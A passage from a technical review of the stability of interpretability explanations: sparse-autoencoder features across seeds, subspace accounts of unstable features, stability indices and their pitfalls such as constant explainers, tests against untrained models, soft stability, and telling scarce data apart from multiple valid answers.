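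Stability can also improve largely because features die. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a small penalty on large weights when training TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The share of live features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, but at $k = 40$ the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features still rose, from fewer than 330 to about 600, but most of the increase in the percentage comes from the smaller total. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mainly by setting a better dictionary size, and they propose comparing it with a small SAE trained without the penalty.

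Their baseline without the penalty was also unusually low, with a mean maximum cosine of at most 0.32. It was 0.79 in the neighbor-crowding study, which used the same model and layer with a dictionary half the size. Shorter training could be one reason. In the neighbor-crowding study, 15% of the labelled features were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* looked at the amount of data directly. It compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, trained on smaller samples, with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. *Same partner* means that the encoder and decoder matchings agree, and *shared* also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7. The figures are for BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features:

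| Training tokens | Same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well before its features stabilize. But the study gives no figure for two SAEs that were both trained on 500 million tokens, and without that comparison we can't tell whether 28.9% is low.

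The results in the same-partner column may also reflect SAEs that started from the same random values. In two of the three published examples of matched features, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, and one of these pairs has a similarity below 0.2. Matching numbers would be almost impossible if the SAEs had started from different random values. Paulo and Belrose warn of a similar effect in an earlier comparison across the layers of Gemma 2, where all the SAEs used the same seed.

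More data doesn't remove instability altogether. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that SAE studies report the percentage of dead features, the rate of duplicates and stability across seeds. The percentage of dead features is essential for interpreting stability across seeds.

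### Features or subspaces?

Gerasimov and colleagues attribute the unstable features to several SAEs finding the same region of the model's activity but dividing it up differently. The region is a *subspace*, the set of all directions that one can build from a few basic ones. For example, two SAEs could both identify the same plane as important but represent it with different pairs of directions, just as two maps of one city could use grids at different angles.

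To test whether this could make features unstable, they built 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, confined 20 of them to a single plane, and trained SAEs on random combinations of the features. The 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. The SAEs recovered the plane itself much better than chance.

In GPT-2, the main directions of the unstable features in one SAE captured almost as much of the unstable features in another SAE as of those in the first. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one SAE also worked nearly as well on another.

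The classifier is the more convincing of the two results, because large subspaces overlap by chance. The unstable features effectively filled 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. Two random subspaces of $m$ dimensions in a space of $n$ share $m^2/n$ dimensions on average, which is the formula for the overlap of random lists. Kuncheva's correction therefore carries over. If $s$ is the number of dimensions shared (in matrix terms, the trace of the product of the two projections), the index is

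$$\frac{s - m^2/n}{m - m^2/n}.$$

With $m = 450$, random subspaces share 59% of their dimensions, so an observed overlap of 80% would score only about 0.5 after correcting for chance. Gerasimov and colleagues compare the subspaces with a random baseline on the artificial data. Using the same baseline for GPT-2 would make their case much stronger. They say their results don't prove every unstable feature arises this way.

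If the subspace account is right, even the stable features may not be the same feature in every SAE. A feature that belongs to a small subspace found by every SAE could have a "match" in each of them by chance. In a plane, a random direction has a similarity of at least 0.7 with a given direction about a quarter of the time, whereas in 768 dimensions this practically never happens.

The neighbor-crowding study checked this by comparing when features fire. Stable features and their matches tended to fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-closest features had a correlation of 0.03 or less. Agreement was highest in the crowded regions, where false matches should be most common. This is good evidence that each stable feature and its match are the same feature. It doesn't contradict the explanation from Gerasimov and colleagues, which concerns unstable features.

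### Same direction, different effect

Firing patterns matter because decoder cosine measures only part of what a feature does. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can point in the same direction but never be active together, and that features that are always active together can point in unrelated directions. In a linear approximation, two features' effects on the output can't be more similar than their activations.

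They also replace one-to-one matching with a method that lets a feature match several others. The method weights each feature by its *energy*, the average of its squared activation, and distributes that weight over the features of the other dictionary so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. In a small model trained on children's stories, one SAE had a feature for "mom", "dad" and "my", and 99% of its weight went to a similar feature in another SAE. That made up only 55% of the second feature's weight, so the second feature also represented other things, which one-to-one matching would not have shown.

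Weighting by energy also shows that dictionaries differ disproportionately in their weakest features. Across six combinations of model and dictionary size, the weakest features, with 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the total mismatch, while the strongest, with half the energy, accounted for 16% to 29%. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features contribute little. The unweighted share of matched features therefore understates stability for most SAE users, except those who care about rare features.

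The most direct test of a match is to remove each feature separately and compare the effects. Li (2026) did this for two vision models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. A pair passed if the two effects differed by at most half the size of the original feature's effect. Depending on the setting, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed. None passed when Li matched features to an SAE with random decoder directions or shuffled the matches among trained features.

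Li's work also shows that 0.7 is too low a threshold for this purpose. Just after the removal, before the later layers have run, the squared difference relative to the first effect is

$$1 + q^2 - 2qc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations, and $q$ is the ratio of their sizes. The pass mark is 0.25. Even with the best possible $q$, the difference is $1 - c^2\rho^2$, so $c\rho$ has to be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 fails by this measure even if both features always fire together. Li fitted a rule for predicting the final result from directions alone, and the decoder threshold came out at 0.96.

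### What would settle the question

The easiest next step is to repeat the firing check on the unstable features. If each one's activations match those of a single feature elsewhere, the threshold is making the features look less stable than they are. If they match only a combination of several features, that supports the subspace account.

A better null model would also help. Rotating the whole dictionary destroys both shared features and shared subspaces, so the analyst can't tell which of them produced the matches. Rotating the second dictionary only within the subspace under study would keep that subspace intact but scramble the individual directions. If just as many pairs still reach 0.7, the matches show only that both SAEs found the same subspace.

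The decisive experiment would extend Li's removal test to groups of unstable features in a language model. Li already tries replacing one feature with up to eight from the other SAE. For each small group of related features, the analyst would compare removing single features with removing their matches in the other SAE, then compare removing everything the group contributes with removing the corresponding part of the other SAE. If only the group removals have the same effect, stability should be measured on subspaces. If neither the single nor the group removals do, the unstable features are specific to one training run.

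Comparing the subspaces spanned by groups of features is informative only if the groups are small. Two random five-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768 dimensions overlap by less than 1% on average, so a close match between two groups of that size is unlikely to be chance. A 450-dimensional subspace would also be of little use as an explanation, because nobody could say what it represents.

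## Whether a stable explanation deserves more trust

Matching features across dictionaries is laborious and worth doing only if stability is evidence that an explanation is right. Researchers disagree about whether it is. Some hold that an explanation that changes under resampling cannot be a fact about the model. Others reply that stability is easy to achieve and may be the wrong goal.

Nogueira and colleagues argue that conclusions are hard to trust if they change greatly after tiny changes in the starting conditions, because they probably don't reflect the real mechanism. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, call reliability a core requirement for explanations. For example, giving a model the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor appears important in the explanation.

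A little arithmetic strengthens the argument. Suppose there is one right set of $k$ candidates, and two runs each select $k$ candidates and find shares $a_1$ and $a_2$ of the right set. The runs must then have at least $(a_1+a_2-1)k$ candidates in common. If $A$ is the mean feature agreement between runs and $\bar a$ is their average accuracy, it follows that

$$\bar a \le \frac{1+A}{2}.$$

Runs that share only 20% of their candidates are at most 60% right on average. Low stability therefore limits accuracy, but runs that agree closely can still be mostly wrong.

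A simulation by Nogueira and colleagues supports the first view. They generated data with 50 relevant and 50 irrelevant features, and chose the penalty of a lasso-type classifier either by fit alone or by fit and stability together:

| Correlation among relevant features | False selections, fit alone | False selections, fit and stability | Relevant features missed, fit alone | Relevant features missed, fit and stability |
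|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 0 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 0 | 38 | 39 |

Aiming for stability removed every false selection with almost no loss, although in the last row the stable list still contained only 11 of the 50 relevant features. But the irrelevant features in this simulation were pure noise, so they could look useful only by chance, which varies from sample to sample. As with stability selection, aiming for stability would not reveal a consistent bias.

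### An explainer that never changes

A program that ignores the model and always selects the first five tokens of the text would score 1 on the Jaccard index, Kuncheva's index and Nogueira's measure. As long as the opening words stay in place, all rows of its selection matrix are identical, and any sensible index gives identical sets the top score. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because the program's choices aren't random.

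Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, state the problem formally. They define the sensitivity of an explanation $\Phi$ as the largest change in its scores within a small distance $r$ of the input $x$:

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|,$$

where $f$ is the model. A constant explanation has a sensitivity of zero, the best possible value. They therefore pair sensitivity with *infidelity*, which compares the change that the explanation predicts with the change that really happens when part of the input is removed. Suppose that deleting "terrible" from a five-word review changes the model's score by 0.6, and deleting any other word changes nothing. An explanation that gives the 0.6 to the first word instead is wrong about two of the five deletions, so its mean squared error is $2 \times 0.36/5 = 0.144$. The correct explanation has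 an error of 0.

Stability and faithfulness don't always conflict. Yeh and colleagues replaced each explanation with an average of the explanations for nearby inputs, and in most cases both sensitivity and infidelity improved, presumably because averaging removes noise. But if the neighbourhood is wide enough, every input gets the same explanation, as with a constant explainer. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that averaging over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness.

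Nearly constant explainers do well in one published comparison. Sengupta and colleagues score reliability as $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the explanation after a small disturbance. Mutual information and HSIC, which measure how strongly each feature is associated with the output across a whole dataset, scored among the highest. These measures give every input the same explanation, so noise in one input can hardly affect it. Sengupta and colleagues call the two "non-explanatory reference baselines" and present their index as a complement to tests of faithfulness. Anyone who used the index alone to choose a method could easily end up with one that explains no individual prediction.

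### Equivalent models and untrained models

Zafar and colleagues proposed two tests that together detect the constant explainer. The first, which is the comparison behind the film-review lists, uses two trained models that differ only in their initial values, and their explanations should have a high overlap. The second compares a trained model with an untrained one, and the overlap should be low. The constant explainer has an overlap of 1 in both tests, so it passes the first and fails the second.

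These are the mean Jaccard indices for the top quarter of tokens, over four datasets and four models. The chance level is about 0.14.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

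Simple gradients scored best in the first column, but on average they didn't distinguish a trained model from an untrained one at all. SHAP did much better, except for RoBERTa on film reviews, where its overlap was 0.85 with the untrained model and only 0.50 with the equivalent trained one.

In the untrained model, however, Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers on top of the encoder. The encoder kept what it had learned about words, so some of the overlap could reflect real similarities between the two models.

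*More Than Words* (2021) applied both tests to sentences as well as tokens. For SHAP and BERT on film reviews, the top quarter of sentences was identical for two equivalent models in 53% of cases, while the top quarter of tokens never was. This is partly because sentences are easier to match. An average review has ten sentences and 232 words, so a perfect match requires agreement on two or three sentences, compared with about 58 words. The next table shows how much the median Jaccard index changed, in percentage points, from tokens to sentences. Each range covers four models.

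| Dataset | Sentences per text | Equivalent models | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10 | +5 to +22 | −17 to +14 |
| Medical abstracts | 8 | +9 to +17 | −17 to +2 |
| Wikipedia articles | 117 | −25 to −4 | −44 to −6 |

Sentences did better in 8 of 12 cases on the first test and 10 of 12 on the second. But in the first test on Wikipedia articles, which have many sentences, both overlaps fell by about the same amount for three of the four models, so sentences were hardly better at distinguishing trained from untrained models. With integrated gradients, sentences did worse on the second test in 10 of 12 cases.

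The researchers also ran SHAP ten times on the same model and text. Using sentences raised the median overlap between runs by 12 to 67 points for trained models and 19 to 66 for untrained ones. The extra stability therefore had little to do with what the models had learned. It more likely arose because ten sentences form only 1,024 possible groups and SHAP drew about 2,070 samples, which left little room for the runs to differ.

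### Recent versions of the two tests

It is hard to find a study that runs both tests on a large generative model, which takes a lot of compute to retrain. The closest recent studies each run only one of the two.

Loncour and colleagues carried out a large version of the equivalent-model test on RoBERTa. In one task, the classifier had to decide whether a ten-word sentence contained the name "John". Explanations agreed even for sentences without the name, where there was no decisive word to highlight and so no obvious reason for agreement. The average correlation between one model's explanation and the mean of the others was about 0.7, compared with about 0 for random explanations. The highest scores tended to fall at the start and end of the sentence and around the word that had replaced the name. Correlating with a mean produces higher values than comparing pairs, and 0.7 corresponds to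 a correlation of roughly 0.5 between two models, which is still high for sentences with no decisive word.

For the second test, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing every finding with a random-weights baseline, which it calls "a low bar". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) agrees that such checks are necessary but that a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

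The analyst can also randomise the explanation tool instead of the model. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to study how fine-tuning changes a model's internal activity, and found a change almost 16 standard deviations beyond the variation between seeds. When the researchers replaced the SAE's learned directions with random ones, they found a change of about 17 standard deviations, although on a different similarity measure. The effect was therefore highly reproducible, but it wasn't evidence about the features the SAE had learned. They tried only one set of random directions, so others might give different results.

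### What a high score is good for

There is little direct evidence on whether a high stability score is useful in practice. Kuncheva looked for some in ten datasets, using a search procedure that built a list of features by repeatedly adding the one that most reduced a simple classifier's error. The search ran ten times on each dataset, with different random splits of the training data. Kuncheva then compared two ways of getting a final list, using test data that the search hadn't used. One pooled the ten runs by adding up each feature's ranks, and the other took the single run with the lowest error in training.

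The pooled list usually had a lower test error than the best single run when the stability index was at least 0.5, and a higher one when the index was below 0.5. This held for eight of the ten datasets, whether the search averaged each error estimate over 10 splits or 100. Kuncheva reports $p < 0.10$, which is true of a one-sided sign test ($p = 0.055$) but not a two-sided one ($p = 0.11$). The threshold of 0.5 also seems to have come from the same results, and Kuncheva warns against generalising.

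The most interesting cases are the three datasets where using more splits pushed the index past 0.5:

| Dataset | Splits | Stability index | Error, pooled | Error, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 10 | 0.24 | 0.294 | 0.167 |
| Image | 100 | 0.55 | 0.199 | 0.281 |
| Scrapie | 10 | 0.26 | 0.198 | 0.178 |
| Scrapie | 100 | 1.00 | 0.189 | 0.193 |
| Spect | 10 | 0.11 | 0.278 | 0.274 |
| Spect | 100 | 0.57 | 0.308 | 0.313 |

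In all three cases, the better choice switched from the best run to the pooled list, as the rule predicts, though only the Image differences are large. But the lower of the two errors rose each time (on Image, from 0.167 to 0.199). These increases are within the margins of error, so they don't show that stability is harmful. At most, the index helped decide how to combine the runs, and it didn't indicate how accurate the result would be. An analyst could try the same comparison on circuits by checking whether a pooled circuit or the best single one is more faithful on new prompts.

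*More Than Words* offers some evidence from human readers, who labelled texts with no highlights, highlighted tokens or highlighted sentences. On film reviews, they were right 87%, 80% and 84% of the time, respectively. Both kinds of highlight lowered accuracy, but sentence highlights, which were more stable, lowered it less. On Wikipedia articles, the figures were 62%, 61% and 65%. Accuracy there was highest with sentence highlights even though they had been less stable than token highlights across equivalent models, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

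### Soft stability

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use the word "stability" for something different. They take a single explanation and ask whether the model keeps its prediction when it sees more of the input. The analyst hides every token outside the explanation and records the prediction, then reveals up to $r$ hidden tokens and checks whether the prediction changes. An explanation is *hard stable* if no choice of extra tokens changes it. *Soft stability* measures how often it survives:

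$$\tau_r = \Pr\left[f(x \odot \alpha') = f(x \odot \alpha)\right].$$

Here $f$ gives the predicted label, $x \odot \alpha$ is the text with only the explanation $\alpha$ visible, and $\alpha'$ is $\alpha$ with at most $r$ tokens added, where every possible addition is equally likely.

Two similar explanations can have different rates. Jin and colleagues show this with LIME and SHAP on an image, but the same can happen with the sentence "The film is not bad and I really enjoyed it." Suppose a classifier labels a text negative if "bad" is visible without "not", and positive otherwise. One explanation is *really*, *enjoyed*, *not*, and the other is *really*, *enjoyed*, *film*. The first has a rate of 1 because "not" is always visible. The second leaves seven words hidden. There are 29 ways to reveal up to two of them, and six reveal "bad" without "not", so its rate is 23/29, or 0.79.

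For long texts the analyst estimates the rate from random samples. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. For an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, that means 150, regardless of the length of the text or the size of the model. This guarantee covers one explanation of one prediction. It doesn't cover what a second run would select.

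A version of the constant-explainer argument also applies to soft stability. Soft stability compares the prediction after revealing more tokens with the prediction from the explanation alone, not with the prediction for the full text. Suppose an explanation consists of the first five tokens of a negative review, which are neutral, and the classifier labels them positive. Revealing two more neutral tokens won't change that label, so the explanation gets a high stability rate even though it produces the wrong label. The analyst should therefore also check that the explanation alone produces the model's original prediction. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the stability rate separated explanation methods clearly on images but much less clearly for RoBERTa on tweets.

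Explanations can be fully stable by one measure and completely unstable by the other. If a review contains six separate words of praise, one run might select three of them and another run the other three. Each explanation could have a stability rate of 1, even though the Jaccard index between them is 0.

### Too little data or several right answers

Neither run in that example is wrong. The ceiling on accuracy at the start of this section doesn't apply, because it holds only when there is a single right set. Low stability can therefore mean either that there is too little data to find the right answer or that there are several right answers.

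More data can solve the first problem. *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer* describes a calculation with 20,000 genes, of which 200 really differ between two groups of patients. With five patients per group, 182 of the top 200 genes would be false positives. With 56 per group, only 5% would be. The review also reports that gene lists from small samples can be unstable. Across 500 random draws of 78 patients from 97, 564 different genes appeared in at least one 50-gene list.

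More data does not solve the second problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits can replicate a model's behaviour with zero error. Similarly, the impossibility theorem for correlated features describes good models that rank the same features differently.

Plotting stability against sample size helps to tell the two apart. Suppose two candidates compete for the last place on a list, and each run picks the one with the higher measured score. If one is truly better, noise matters less as the sample grows, and the runs come to agree. If they are exactly tied, two runs agree half the time however large the sample is. The table gives the probability that two independent runs pick the same candidate, assuming that with 100 prompts the noise in the difference between the scores is as large as the "clear" gap:

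| True gap | 25 prompts | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| One tenth of that | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A curve that climbs towards 1 as the sample grows suggests too little data, while one that levels off below 1 suggests several answers. The middle row shows that the test can't distinguish a very small gap from a tie until the sample is enormous. For most purposes this hardly matters, because candidates that close should be reported as tied.

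Gene lists can overlap little both because there is too little data and because different lists can give nearly the same predictions. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, combined eight breast cancer datasets into one with 1,372 samples. The overlap between independently developed gene lists rose steadily with sample size but reached only 16.56% at 600 samples, so more data would probably have raised it further. With only 300 samples, however, the different lists already gave the same predictions 94.61% of the time.

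Kuncheva's experiment gives a rougher version of the same plot, but it increases the number of splits per error estimate instead of the amount of data. Going from 10 splits to 100 raised the stability index from 0.26 to 1.00 on the Scrapie dataset but left it at about 0.55 on Ionosphere. Noise in the error estimates therefore explains the instability on Scrapie, but apparently not on Ionosphere. In SAEs, the share of unstable features also levelled off as the training data grew, and those features contributed little to the reconstruction.

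The plot's horizontal axis has to be the amount of data in each run, not the number of runs, since extra runs only make the estimate of stability more precise. The samples should also be independent. If the analyst draws 90 of the same 100 prompts each time, the runs will agree mainly because they share most of their data, and the curve will rise to 1 even for exact ties. Everything else, including the model and the kind of prompt, has to stay fixed. *Quantifying stability in gene list ranking across microarray derived clinical biomarkers* compared breast cancer studies and found that genes strongly linked to relapse in one study were often not significant in another. Differences between sources can therefore keep the curve low even when each source has a single right answer.

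Even a curve that reaches 1 doesn't prove that the explanation is unique. The search algorithm may return the same circuit on every run even when another works equally well. To look for alternatives, the analyst can remove some of the selected candidates from the pool, run the procedure again and measure the faithfulness of the new explanation. Ein-Dor and colleagues did much the same when they skipped the top 70 genes and found that the next 70 predicted just as well. If the second explanation is as faithful as the first, the analyst should report both, however stable the first was.
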